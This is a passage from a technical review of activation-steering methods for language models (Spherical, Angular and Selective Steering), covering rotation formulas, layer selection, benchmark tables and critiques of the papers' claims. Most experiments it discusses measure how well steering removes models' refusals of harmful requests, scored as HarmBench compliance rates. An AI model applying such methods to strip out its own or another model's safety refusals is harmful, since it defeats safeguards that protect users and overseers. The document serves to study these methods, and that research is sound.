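| | SADI-HEAD | 41.7 | 97.0 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| | Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

The reported gain of about 10 points over additive methods covers TruthfulQA, COPA (picking the likelier cause or effect of an event) and StoryCloze (picking the better ending to a story). On Llama, the method from You and colleagues scored 95% on COPA and 89.1% on StoryCloze, against 84% and 79% for the best competitor. The COPA test had only 100 questions, so the lead there was 11 questions. On three other benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension and pronoun-style puzzles, the lead was at most 1.4 points. On Qwen, the method's TruthfulQA score was 8.4 points above the best other steering method and 5.3 above the five-example prompt.

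The free-form gains are smaller, and in Llama they came entirely from informativeness, since the rate of true answers fell slightly. The prompt instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, and such a reply counts as true but uninformative. In Qwen, ITI and CAA raised the truth rate to about 99% but lowered informativeness by 20 points, which looks more like excessive caution than broken text. Neither judge measures repetition or grammar, so these scores are only indirect evidence of coherence.

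Adding the five examples to Spherical Steering in Llama raised MC1 further, from 50.0% to 52.4%, but lowered the generation score from 54.6% to 42.8%. This was still above the 38.9% achieved with the examples alone.

### Rotation, gate or per-token strength

Rotating an activation is equivalent to adding a matched amount of the target direction and then rescaling, so any advantage over ordinary addition must come from which tokens the method edits, how far it rotates each activation, or how the restored norm affects later writes to the residual stream.

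You et al. tested the gate in Qwen by comparing the gated method with an ungated version that rotated every token's activation the same fraction of the way toward the target direction. On multiple choice, the ungated version still beat the additive baselines, so most of the gain over them doesn't depend on the gate. Its score peaked at a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.8. On free-form answers, the ungated version's score fell sharply once the strength passed 0.6, while the gated version's stayed stable up to 1.0.

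The gate gave less protection in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where You and colleagues set the threshold at $-0.05$ and edited layer 24. As the strength increased to 1.0, MC1 rose from 27.1% to 46.2%, but the share of informative answers fell from 95.8% to 11.7%. The best generation score came at a strength of only 0.5. The formula suggests why full strength is so damaging, since with these settings a token that starts at $-0.15$ ends within half a degree of $s$ and keeps almost none of its own content. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising even as the answers became less informative, so the ten-point gain is weak evidence about the quality of the text.

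Even the ungated version adjusts its strength for each token, because it removes a fixed fraction of the angle to the target regardless of the activation's norm. CAA's fixed coefficient turns a long activation less than a short one. Beating CAA therefore doesn't show that rotation itself is better. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that two norm-preserving edits can differ in quality when they distribute the rotation differently across tokens, which suggests that per-token strength explains part of the advantage over CAA.

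You et al. offer a second argument, based on effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which the tokens' activations spread. Effective rank falls as the activations become more alike. The researchers compared ten strengths of CAA with ten of rotation at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When both methods lowered effective rank by about 50, rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher on multiple choice.

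The paper describes this rotation as ungated, but with $\kappa = 20$, the reported setting of $\beta = 0.999$ would restrict steering to tokens with scores below $-0.19$. If the value is a typo for something near $-1$, which the paper elsewhere calls ungated, the formula reduces to $t = \alpha p_F$. The fraction of the angle removed for a token with a score of 0.1 would then be less than 2% of the fraction removed for a strongly negative one. Unless the code bypassed the formula, the comparison still mixes the effect of rotation with the effect of selecting which tokens to steer.

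Later work has not fully separated the effect of the rotation's geometry from that of the gate. *Steering Geometry* (2026) uses the gated method as a baseline for steering toward human values. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applies the gated method with a threshold of $-0.15$ and warns that part of its results reflects both effects, since it ran no ungated version.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) provides a closer test. It builds a safety method on spherical rotation and compares it with a matched additive update along the tangent, the straight line that touches the sphere at the activation. Rotation scored higher on safety, and both versions largely preserved the activations of benign prompts. But a straight step turns an activation less than an arc of the same length. For example, a step as long as a 60-degree arc turns it by only 46 degrees. If the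 experiment matched the two updates by length, rotation may have scored higher partly because it turned the activations further.

### What per-token rotation costs

A fixed steering vector can be added to a layer's bias in advance, so applying it adds no computation. A rotation depends on the activation, so the model must compute a norm, a dot product and a few trigonometric functions for every token at every edited layer. These operations take little computation compared with a layer's matrix multiplications, and *Spherical Steering* adds little running time, according to a plain-language summary on the ICML conference site. Pham and Nguyen found that the Householder method, which needs more computation because it uses angle networks, slowed Llama2 from 2.33 samples per second to 2.18 with one edited layer and to 1.98 with five.

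A second problem arises when an activation points almost exactly away from $s$. Many equally short paths lead from $-s$ to $s$ on a sphere, and the activation's tiny component perpendicular to $s$ determines which one the rotation follows. For example, if two tokens lie one degree from $-s$ on opposite sides, they are two degrees apart, but rotating each halfway to $s$ leaves them 179 degrees apart. At exactly $-s$, the slerp formula divides by zero. You and colleagues make an exception for activations that already point along $s$ and need no rotation, but not for those at $-s$. Scores close to $-1$ should be rare in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Still, the gate assigns its largest fractions to the activations nearest $-s$, so an implementation needs a rule for them, such as skipping the edit or choosing a fixed $v$.

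Like rescaled addition, rotation shortens the rest of the activation to $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the norm. The gate limits this loss to fewer tokens but makes it severe for the tokens it selects. At the settings in the table above, a token that starts at $-0.1$ keeps only about 39% of the length of the rest of its activation.

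## Rotating within a fixed plane

The rotations described so far use a plane that contains each token's activation. Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, NeurIPS 2025) instead uses the same plane for every token at every layer. This plane contains the steering direction and a second direction chosen in advance. The method rotates the part of an activation that lies in the plane and leaves the rest unchanged.

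Vu and Nguyen argue for a fixed plane mainly because it reduces side effects. A plane drawn through an activation contains whatever else is prominent in that activation, such as the topic of a film review, so rotating within it disturbs that content too. They also argue that a fixed plane saves computation, and that one plane can serve every layer because a behaviour seems to have much the same direction in each.

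### Building the plane

For the film-review example, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run favourable and unfavourable texts through the model and record the last token's activation after every normaliser. Each layer has two, so a model with 28 layers gives 56 recording points.
2. At each point, take the usual difference of means as a candidate direction $d_i$.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest average cosine to all the candidates, and divide it by its length. This is the steering direction $s$.
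4. Apply principal component analysis to the candidates. This standard technique finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, the first principal component, written $q$ here.
5. Remove the part of $q$ that lies along $s$ and rescale what remains to length 1.

The last step gives the plane two perpendicular axes of length 1:

$$b_1 = s, \qquad b_2 = \frac{q - \langle q, s\rangle s}{\lVert q - \langle q, s\rangle s\rVert}.$$

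In the main experiments, Vu and Nguyen steered refusal, contrasting 416 requests that chat models normally refuse with 512 ordinary ones. They left out the recording point near the final layer, where the difference between the two sets spikes. They suspect the spike reflects a filtering step just before the model produces a token. Building the plane took about 15 minutes on one GPU.

The first axis has a clear meaning, but the second is harder to interpret. The candidates are estimates of one feature at different depths, so $b_2$ mostly captures how the estimate changes from layer to layer. It is neither the opposite of $s$ nor a second chosen behaviour. Its sign is also arbitrary, because $q$ and $-q$ are equally good principal components. Switching the sign mirrors every angle in the plane, so a setting of 140° in one model may correspond to 220° in another.

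### Target angles and offset angles

To steer an activation $x$, the method first computes its projection onto the plane,

$$p = \langle x, b_1\rangle b_1 + \langle x, b_2\rangle b_2,$$

then replaces $p$ with a vector of the same length that points at the target angle $\theta$, measured from $s$:

$$x' = x - p + \lVert p\rVert\left(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2\right).$$

The rotation leaves $x - p$, the part of the activation outside the plane, unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside. The activation therefore keeps its norm under this formula, although *Selective Steering* disputes that the method preserves the norm in practice.

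For example, a token might have norm 10 and in-plane coordinates $(1, 2)$. Its component along $s$ has length 1, so its concept score is 0.10. The in-plane part has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.236$, and the part outside the plane has length 9.75. Setting the target angle to 0° moves the coordinates to $(2.236, 0)$. The norm stays at 10, but the concept score rises only to 0.22.

| Target angle | In-plane coordinates | Concept score | Actual angle to $s$ |
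|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2.24, 0) | 0.22 | 77.1° |
| 60° | (1.12, 1.94) | 0.11 | 83.6° |
| 90° | (0, 2.24) | 0 | 90.0° |
| 120° | (−1.12, 1.94) | −0.11 | 96.4° |
| 180° | (−2.24, 0) | −0.22 | 102.9° |

Moving the target angle from 0° to 180° changes the actual angle between the activation and the concept by only 26 degrees. In general,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert p\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\cos\theta,$$

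so the concept score can never exceed the share of the activation's length that lies in the plane. To reach a score of 0.7, a token of norm 10 would need an in-plane length of at least 7. The share also varies between tokens. If the same token had coordinates $(1, 0.2)$ instead, a target of 0° would raise its score from 0.10 only to 0.102. One target angle therefore gives different tokens different concept scores, as one coefficient does in plain addition.

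Because rotation preserves length, increasing the token's component along the concept direction shrinks its component along the second axis. In the example, the token had 2 units along $b_2$ before the rotation to 0° and none after it. The rotation erases whatever the model stored along $b_2$, so a fixed plane limits side effects to one direction but doesn't eliminate them.

Past 180°, the concept scores repeat in reverse order. A target of 240° gives the same score as 120° and differs only in the sign of the component along $b_2$. The full circle therefore offers more settings than addition but no new concept scores.

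Vu and Nguyen also define rotation by an offset angle, which turns every projection by the same angle $\phi$. An offset can strengthen the concept in one token and weaken it in another. For example, a turn of −63.4° moves a token at $(1, 2)$ to $(2.24, 0)$, which increases its component along $s$ from 1 to 2.24. The same turn moves a token at $(2, 1)$ past $s$ to $(1.79, -1.34)$, which reduces that component from 2 to 1.79. Vu and Nguyen use target angles in their experiments.

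Vu and Nguyen describe addition and directional ablation as special cases of Angular Steering, but the cap limits this claim. They prove it by rotating the activation in the plane that contains both the activation and $s$, so the proof applies to per-token rotation and not to the fixed plane they propose. For the token above, addition with a coefficient of 8.75 produces a score of 0.7, which no target angle in the fixed plane can match.

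Such a small turn can change what a model writes because Angular Steering makes many of them, and the cap limits each one separately. The method edits the input to every attention and MLP block, which is the normaliser's output, not the residual stream. A 28-layer model therefore gets 56 small turns per token, and their effects on the blocks' updates can add up.

### The adaptive mask

The basic method rotates every token. Adaptive Angular Steering rotates only those whose activation has a positive component along $s$. Its mask is

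$$m = \max\left(0, \operatorname{sign}\langle x, s\rangle\right),$$

which equals 1 for these tokens and 0 for the others, and the steered activation is

$$x' = x + m\left(\lVert p\rVert\left(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2\right) - p\right).$$

A token at $(1, 2)$ turns as before, while one at $(-1, 2)$ stays where it is.

This mask suits removing or reversing a behaviour. If $s$ represents unfavourable sentiment and the target is 180°, the method rotates tokens that lean toward $s$ away from it, and the rest need no change. The mask selects the wrong tokens for strengthening a behaviour. If $s$ represents favourable sentiment and the target is 0°, the method rotates tokens that already lean toward $s$ and skips those that lean away. The gate in Spherical Steering does the reverse, since it acts on activations that lean away from the target. To strengthen a behaviour with the adaptive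 version, a user can define $s$ as the opposite behaviour and rotate away from it.

The mask also creates a sharp boundary. With a target of 180°, a token at $(0.01, 2)$ moves to $(-2, 0)$, but its neighbour at $(-0.01, 2)$ doesn't move. Vu and Nguyen mention that users can change the threshold, but they don't test other values.

They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 36 target angles spaced 10 degrees apart. Without the mask, the models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherent text at every angle, but the two 3B models often became incoherent over a wide range of angles. Llama-3.2-3B produced stray refusal phrases in several languages, and Qwen2.5-3B did so mainly in Chinese, although the prompts were in English. With the mask, perplexity was lower, steadier and closer to that of the unsteered model.

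Vu and Nguyen attribute the problem to interference. A small model has fewer dimensions, so several features may overlap in the plane, and rotating one also rotates the others. The 3B models might also have a larger share of each activation in the plane and so receive larger edits. Measuring that share in each model would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Coherence in the two planes

Vu and Nguyen also ran the adaptive method in the per-token plane. They used the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered answers at each target angle. The table gives the mean and maximum perplexity over these angles.

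| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane: mean | Fixed plane: maximum | Per-token plane: mean | Per-token plane: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.58 | 2.93 | 4.03 | 5.61 | 56.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.75 | 4.82 | 33.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.25 | 3.21 | 6.03 | 3.62 | 12.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.99 | 8.77 | 17.16 | 3.73 | 33.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.94 | 9.39 | 15.73 | 15.29 | 62.18 |
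| Gemma-2-9B | 2.23 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 8.30 | 35.08 |

The maximum was higher in the per-token plane for all six models. Small changes in angle also had a larger effect there. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 10-degree step changed perplexity by an average of 2.40 in the per-token plane and 0.06 in the fixed plane. Vu and Nguyen report that steering in the per-token plane often produced gibberish.

The rotation formula preserves the norm in both planes, but the text stayed readable with only one of them. Preserving the norm is therefore not enough to keep the text coherent.

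The comparison is much weaker evidence that the fixed plane isolates the behaviour better, because the same target angle means a far larger edit in the per-token plane. Consider the token with norm 10 and a score of 0.10 again:

- At 0°, per-token rotation turns the activation by 84 degrees, onto $s$ itself, and erases everything else in it. Rotation in the fixed plane turns it by 13.5 degrees.
- At 90°, per-token rotation only removes the small component along $s$, a turn of 5.7 degrees.
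- At 270°, with the second axis along the token's remaining content, per-token rotation reverses all of that content, a turn of 174 degrees. In the fixed plane, no setting turns this token by more than 26 degrees.

The benchmark results fit this pattern. In the per-token plane, accuracy fell substantially at most angles but returned to the unsteered level near 90°, where the edit is smallest. In the fixed plane, Gemma-2-9B's perplexity stayed between 2.12 and 2.25 at every angle, but its behaviour also changed the least of any model, so its perplexity may have stayed stable because the edit had little effect. A fairer test would therefore compare the planes at settings that change behaviour by the same amount.

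Low perplexity can also be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B is the only model in the table with a lower mean perplexity in the per-token plane than in the fixed one, which could reflect better text or repetition. Perplexity also drops when a steered model stops refusing, because the unsteered models assigned lower perplexity to compliant answers than to refusals. A mean below the unsteered value therefore doesn't prove that fluency improved.

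### Comparison with tuned addition

Vu and Nguyen compared rotation with addition on 104 requests that the models normally refuse. They measured control by the share of answers that the HarmBench classifier, an automatic judge, counted as complying. They tuned both methods and applied them at all layers.

The two methods had identical HarmBench scores in each of the six models, ranging from 62.5% in Gemma-2-9B to 87.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. On a second classifier, rotation led by two answers in Qwen2.5-7B and by one in Qwen2.5-14B, and the methods tied in the other four.

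The near-perfect ties are expected because this comparison ran both methods in the per-token plane, where matched addition and rotation give an activation the same direction. The scores therefore don't compare the proposed fixed plane with addition. The perplexity table includes the fixed plane but not addition at a tuned strength. Neither experiment measures control and coherence together for fixed-plane rotation and tuned addition.

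The remaining claim is that rotation is easier to tune. Addition required a separate coefficient for each layer, with no upper limit, while rotation required one angle between 0° and 360°, so 36 settings cover the whole range at 10-degree intervals. This practical advantage doesn't depend on the fixed plane. Matched addition offers most of the same advantage, because its only setting is a target concept score.

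### Control around the circle

The models' behaviour changed gradually with the angle of rotation in the fixed plane. Each model refused most of the test requests across one arc of angles and few across the opposing arc, with mixed answers in between. A larger language model sorted the answers into refusals, tactful redirections, indirect answers and direct answers, and its labels generally showed the same progression. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B, though still visible.

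Vu and Nguyen tested how steering with the mask on affected other abilities, using tinyBenchmarks, a suite of six standard tests cut to 100 questions each. Accuracy stayed close to the unsteered level around most of the circle and sometimes exceeded it, though a difference of a few points means little with 100 questions.

Qwen2.5-3B was the outlier, with accuracy falling on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen again attribute this to interference from other features in the plane. Part of the fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, occurred because the model often found the right number but didn't present it in the expected form. The mask therefore improved coherence in the 3B models without fully protecting their other abilities.

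The method also worked on emotion. Vu and Nguyen built one plane for happiness and sadness and another for anger and calmness, then steered the model's answers to ordinary instructions. EmoLLM, a language model trained to rate emotion, scored the answers. The happiness score was low at 0°, rose gradually until 140°, and fell between 290° and 310°. When asked how it was feeling, the model steered to 0° described itself as numb, and the model steered to 230° described itself as "absolutely fabulous". The anger score was high from 0° to 50°, fell between 60° and 120°, and stayed low until 180° before rising again.

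The happiness score rose over about 140 degrees but fell over about 20. If only the component along $s$ mattered, the rise and fall would span equal angles, and the scores at 50° and 310° would match. The second axis evidently affects the emotion too, so the target angle is better treated as a setting to calibrate by experiment than as a measure of how much of the concept the activation contains. The emotion tests include sample answers but no perplexity or benchmark scores, so they are better evidence of control than of fluency.

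### Planes with random axes

To check whether the choice of plane mattered, Vu and Nguyen replaced one or both axes with random directions. With two random axes, steering had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, behaviour changed erratically and the text was often incoherent or irrelevant.

They conclude that the axes must be meaningful for the behaviour. That is probably right, but the size of the edit could explain much of the result. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the component of an activation $x$ that lies in a random plane typically has length $\lVert x\rVert\sqrt{2/d}$. For an activation of norm 10 with 4,000 entries, this is 0.22, a tenth of the length in the worked example. Rotating such a small component would do little even if its direction mattered a great deal. The incoherence in Qwen2.5-3B is harder to explain this way.

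Pairing $s$ with one random axis made control weaker and less smooth in most models. Qwen2.5-7B kept robust control, and in Llama-3.2-3B the arc of strong refusal moved to different angles. Control may have weakened because a random second axis adds almost no length, so a token with a component of 1 along $s$ has an in-plane length of only about 1.01. Rotating it to 0° leaves it nearly unchanged, and rotating it to 180° does little more than flip the sign of its concept score. The principal component is a better second axis partly because activations have more length along it that rotation can move onto $s$.

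### Running cost

Vu and Nguyen added the method to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The method slowed generation by between 0.2% (Gemma-2-9B) and 3.8% (Qwen2.5-7B).

A more efficient implementation could probably reduce the computation. The published version finds the projection by multiplying each activation by a full square matrix, which takes 16 million multiplications for an activation with 4,000 entries. Computing the two coordinates in the plane separately and recombining them takes about 16,000. Using a per-token plane takes a similar number, so computation is a weak reason to prefer a fixed plane.

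### Tests by other groups

A cap on the concept score should limit both the damage the method does and its effect on behaviour. A separate group, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), compared Angular Steering with plain addition in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, again using refusal as the test behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, Angular Steering preserved benchmark accuracy but changed the behaviour in less than 10% of cases. Addition changed it in 30–40% of cases but lowered benchmark performance by 10–20%. Their explanation, which matches the algebra above, is that it is hard to reach a chosen cosine with the steering direction by rotating within a fixed plane.

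Nguyen and colleagues also tested per-token rotation in the same model. Averaged over a range of strengths, it changed the behaviour in 19.3% of cases, with a perplexity of 2.15. The strength settings don't correspond to Vu and Nguyen's target angles, and some settings may have done much worse than the average. Still, the per-token plane appears to be able to give more control than a fixed one without badly degrading the text, as long as the rotation isn't extreme. Nguyen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason than Vu and Nguyen to look for the best settings for Angular Steering.

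Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, found that the rotation angle gave unreliable control over sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts. They steered at a single layer in three models on three datasets. On average, the best angle raised the share of honest answers by 2.2 percentage points and lowered the share of sycophantic ones by 2.0, but the worst angles lowered the honest share by 11.8 points and raised the sycophantic share by 13.2. Changing the angle made little difference in Llama-3.1-8B, while opposite angles led to similar behaviour in Gemma-2-9B.

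Chen and colleagues also measured whether behaviour moved steadily in one direction as the setting increased. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly steady increase, Angular Steering averaged −0.29, plain addition −0.12 and their own method 0.92. This measure suits a circular setting poorly because the concept score turns back by design if a sweep goes past 180°, so even a method that works perfectly would score badly. The small improvements in honesty are more informative, although editing only one layer puts a capped method at a disadvantage, since Angular Steering normally edits every block's input.

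A fixed plane also handles only one behaviour. *ORBIT* (2026) addresses how to combine several rotations without interference. Suppose one plane controls sentiment and another formality. Unless the planes are perpendicular, the second rotation changes the coordinates that the first set. Adding several steering vectors is also difficult, because their lengths vary between layers and the longest can dominate the sum.

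*ORBIT* describes Angular Steering as rotating in the per-token plane, which is the plane of the steering direction and the remainder of the activation. Vu and Nguyen used that plane in their comparison with addition but proposed rotating in the fixed plane. "Angular Steering" can therefore refer to two methods with very different limits, so comparing results across experiments requires checking which plane each one used.

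## Choosing which layers to rotate

Angular Steering rotates the input to every attention and MLP block. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (January 2026) attribute much of the incoherence in small models to rotating at every block. They argue that many layers don't yet represent the behaviour clearly, so rotating there disturbs other content without adding control. Their method keeps the fixed plane but rotates only in layers that pass a simple test.

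### The sign test

Dang and Ngo build the plane as Vu and Nguyen do, from 416 requests that chat models normally refuse and 416 ordinary ones. At each layer $k$, they then project the mean activation of each class onto the steering direction $s$:

$$m_+^{(k)} = \langle \mu_+^{(k)}, s\rangle, \qquad m_-^{(k)} = \langle \mu_-^{(k)}, s\rangle.$$

The method steers layer $k$ only if the two numbers have opposite signs, that is, if $m_+^{(k)} m_-^{(k)} < 0$. In those layers it turns the in-plane part of every activation by the same offset angle $\phi$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activation's coordinates along the axes $b_1 = s$ and $b_2$, the new coordinates are

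$$(a_1\cos\phi - a_2\sin\phi,\;\; a_1\sin\phi + a_2\cos\phi),$$

and everything outside the plane stays the same.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both classes project close to zero in the early layers and overlap heavily. They separate to opposite sides of zero in the middle layers, and the separation weakens towards the final layers. Calibration takes about two minutes on one GPU.

The test doesn't measure how strongly a layer represents the feature, although Dang and Ngo say that opposite signs show a strong representation. A layer with class means at 0.1 and −0.1 passes, while one with means at 5 and 3 fails, even though its means are ten times further apart.

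A better argument for the test is that rotation turns activations around the origin. Suppose $s$ represents favourable sentiment in film reviews, and favourable texts average 2 along it while unfavourable ones average −1.5. A half turn ($\phi = 180°$) moves the unfavourable mean to 1.5, close to the favourable mean. If the means are 5 and 3 instead, the half turn moves the unfavourable mean from 3 to −3, further from the favourable one. Rotation can therefore move one class towards the other most easily when zero lies between their means. The position of zero does not matter for additive steering, because adding a vector shifts all activations by the same amount.

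Other selection methods score how well the two classes separate. *Predictable Steering* measures this along the steering direction with the discriminability index $d'$, which reliably identified the best layer for steering Gemma-2-9B on five multiple-choice datasets about behaviour. *LayerNavigator* (NeurIPS 2025) combines discriminability with a measure of consistency and reuses the activations already recorded for the steering vector. Combining a separation score with the sign test would exclude layers where the two classes have opposite signs but are only slightly separated.

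An offset turn also moves both classes, because the method has no mask. A half turn that makes unfavourable tokens favourable also does the reverse. The refusal tests don't show this effect because all 104 test requests come from one class. A half turn should therefore push ordinary questions towards refusal. Yet in Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on each of five 100-question benchmarks stayed within one question of the unsteered model's. The turn may be too small to make the model refuse a plainly innocent question, but benchmark accuracy is only an indirect check, and confirming this would require measuring refusals on ordinary requests.

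### Comparing sets of layers

To test the selection rule, Dang and Ngo applied the same norm-preserving offset rotation to five sets of layers in three models. They measured control with the HarmBench score, the share of compliant answers.

| Layers rotated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| All | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 0% | 24.0% |
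| First half | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Random half | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |

The low scores have two causes. When the first half or a random half of the layers was rotated, the models kept refusing, and at least 97% of their answers contained a stock refusal phrase. When all layers were rotated, refusal phrases almost disappeared, but many answers still didn't count as complying.

A second classifier, PolyGuard, helps explain the all-layers result. It flagged 98% of the answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B as unsafe, while HarmBench flagged 31%. Dang and Ngo read the answers and found that PolyGuard often flags repetitive or garbled text. Rotating every layer thus seems to have removed the refusals, as rotating the selected layers did, but it also damaged the answers, which stayed readable when only the selected layers were rotated.

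The experiment supports choosing layers carefully, but it is weaker evidence for the sign test in particular. Dang and Ngo report that the selected layers are mostly in the middle of the network, but they didn't test a simple range of middle layers. The first and second halves of the network each contain only part of that region, and a random half contains on average only half of the selected layers. Since a rotation in a fixed plane can change the concept score only slightly at each block, leaving out some of the useful layers may be enough to make steering fail.

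They also chose the angle that worked best for the selected layers and used it for every other set. Another angle might have suited the other sets better, so the gaps in the table are probably too large.

### Control and repetition in eight models

The main experiments compared the method with Angular Steering at all layers, with and without the adaptive mask. The control columns below give the HarmBench score at each method's best angle. The repetition columns give the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones, averaged over all angles.

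| Model | Control: no mask | Control: mask | Control: selective | Repetition: no mask | Repetition: mask | Repetition: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.2% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 84.6% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 9.9% | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.5% | 39.4% | 74.0% | 46.5% | 41.5% | 5.2% |
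| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 70.2% | 84.6% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 13.8% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 74.0% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 41.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 67.3% | 68.3% | 98.9% | 51.2% | 15.0% |

The paper's headline 5.5-fold improvement in control was measured on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against the version without a mask. Against the masked version, the improvement on that model is 1.9-fold. The other clear gains are on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. On the remaining five models, the lead over the masked version is at most three points.

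The reduction in repetition is broader, but it has exceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Selective Steering produced more repetition than any other method compared. In Gemma-2-9B it produced much less repetition than the other two rotations, but 15% of its four-word sequences were still repeats, compared with 0.2% under directional ablation (which also produced less repetition in four other models). In both models, the standard deviation of its repetition rate across angles was larger than the average, so some angles must have produced very repetitive text.

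Dang and Ngo report that perplexity never rose above their threshold of 2.0 at any angle in any model. That result doesn't rule out loops, since repetitive text can have low perplexity.

The small Qwen models mixed languages less with a mask. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of characters that were Latin letters, digits or common punctuation rose from 76% without a mask to almost 100% with one. This measure detects stray Chinese but would miss a switch from English to Spanish.

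Averaging repetition over all angles can also make a method look more coherent if it leaves the model refusing at more of them, because short refusals contain little repetition. Comparing repetition at the angles that gave the reported control would avoid this.

### Doubts about the baselines

The control table in *Selective Steering* also has a row for activation addition. Its scores are identical to those of unmasked Angular Steering on all four measures in all eight models, which is very unlikely for two different methods.

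The documentation in the *Selective Steering* code repository describes the "addition" mode as a special case of standard rotation, and the repository includes a script that extracts the best angle for it. The table's addition row therefore probably reports standard rotation a second time. If so, the table has no results for ordinary addition with a tuned coefficient. The two rows have matching benchmark results for six models, but this explanation doesn't account for their differences on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

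The conflicting results for Gemma-2-9B are another reason for doubt. With Dang and Ngo's version of unmasked Angular Steering, the model repeated itself almost completely and scored zero on all five benchmarks, whereas Vu and Nguyen had found its text coherent at every angle.

The two implementations may differ in where they edit. Gemma 2 has extra normalisers after each attention and MLP block, and Vu and Nguyen steer only at the normalisers before each block. Rotating at the extra normalisers too could cause more damage, though this is only a guess. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the large gains over unmasked rotation in the Gemma models are weak evidence for layer selection.

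### Does Angular Steering change the norm?

Dang and Ngo's second explanation for the incoherence is wrong. They claim that the published formula for target angles doesn't preserve an activation's norm, and that the resulting distortions accumulate from layer to layer.

In their proof, they set the target angle to 0° and assume that the activation should then stay the same. This is wrong because a target of 0° means "point along $s$", so it should move any activation whose in-plane part points elsewhere. They then show that the activation usually changes and conclude that its norm must change too, which doesn't follow, since two different vectors can have the same norm.

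Pythagoras' theorem shows that the norm stays the same. The formula splits an activation $x$ into its in-plane part $p$ and the remainder $x - p$, which are at right angles. It then replaces $p$ with $\lVert p\rVert u$, where $u$ is a unit vector in the same plane. The new part is also at right angles to the remainder, so

$$\lVert x'\rVert^2 = \lVert x - p\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2\lVert u\rVert^2 = \lVert x - p\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2.$$

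A token of norm 10 with coordinates $(1, 2)$ in the rotation plane has squared length 5 inside the plane and 95 outside it, before and after the rotation.

Dang and Ngo's second proposition leads to the same conclusion, because it proves that turning the in-plane part by any angle preserves the norm. Vu and Nguyen point out when deriving their formula that moving a token from its current angle $\psi$ to a target $\theta$ is a turn by $\theta - \psi$. The target-angle method therefore uses the same rotation matrix as Selective Steering, with a different angle for each token. Rounding errors or axes that aren't exactly perpendicular could change the norm slightly, but they would affect the offset method as well.

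Later work by Chen and colleagues agrees with Vu and Nguyen that Angular Steering is norm-preserving, as does *ORBIT*. The project page for *Selective Steering* still made the opposite claim in March 2026.

### One number, two meanings

Dang and Ngo support the norm claim with a second experiment. They applied both formulas, with the same angle setting, to the same selected layers in three models.

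| Model | Offset formula: control | Target formula: control | Target formula: refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 2.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.6% | 0% | 98.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3% | 1.9% | 97.1% |

Both formulas preserve the norm, so norm preservation cannot explain the gap, although Dang and Ngo attribute it to that. The most obvious alternative is the angle, because they chose the value that worked best as an offset and then used the same number as a target.

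The same angle can have very different effects as an offset and as a target. Suppose $s$ represents unfavourable sentiment and a token's in-plane part points at 300°, leaning towards $s$. An offset of 270° turns it to 210°, where it leans strongly away from $s$, while a target of 270° leaves it at right angles to $s$. The two methods give the same result only for tokens that start at 0°.

The answers also look more like the result of an unsuitable angle than of distorted activations. With the target formula, the models still refused in almost every case, so the steering seems to have had little effect. PolyGuard, which tends to flag garbled text, flagged at most 8% of the answers. When Dang and Ngo chose the best target angle in their main experiments, using all layers, none of these three models produced refusal phrases.

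The choice of formula may still matter, possibly because target angles harm the text by erasing differences between tokens. A target of 180° moves two tokens at $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ to the same point, $(-2.24, 0)$. An offset of 180° moves them to $(-1, -2)$ and $(-2, -1)$, which are as far apart as before. An offset preserves every distance and angle between the tokens it rotates, while a target preserves only the length of each token's in-plane part. After rotation to a target, later blocks can't recover whatever the model had encoded in the in-plane angle.

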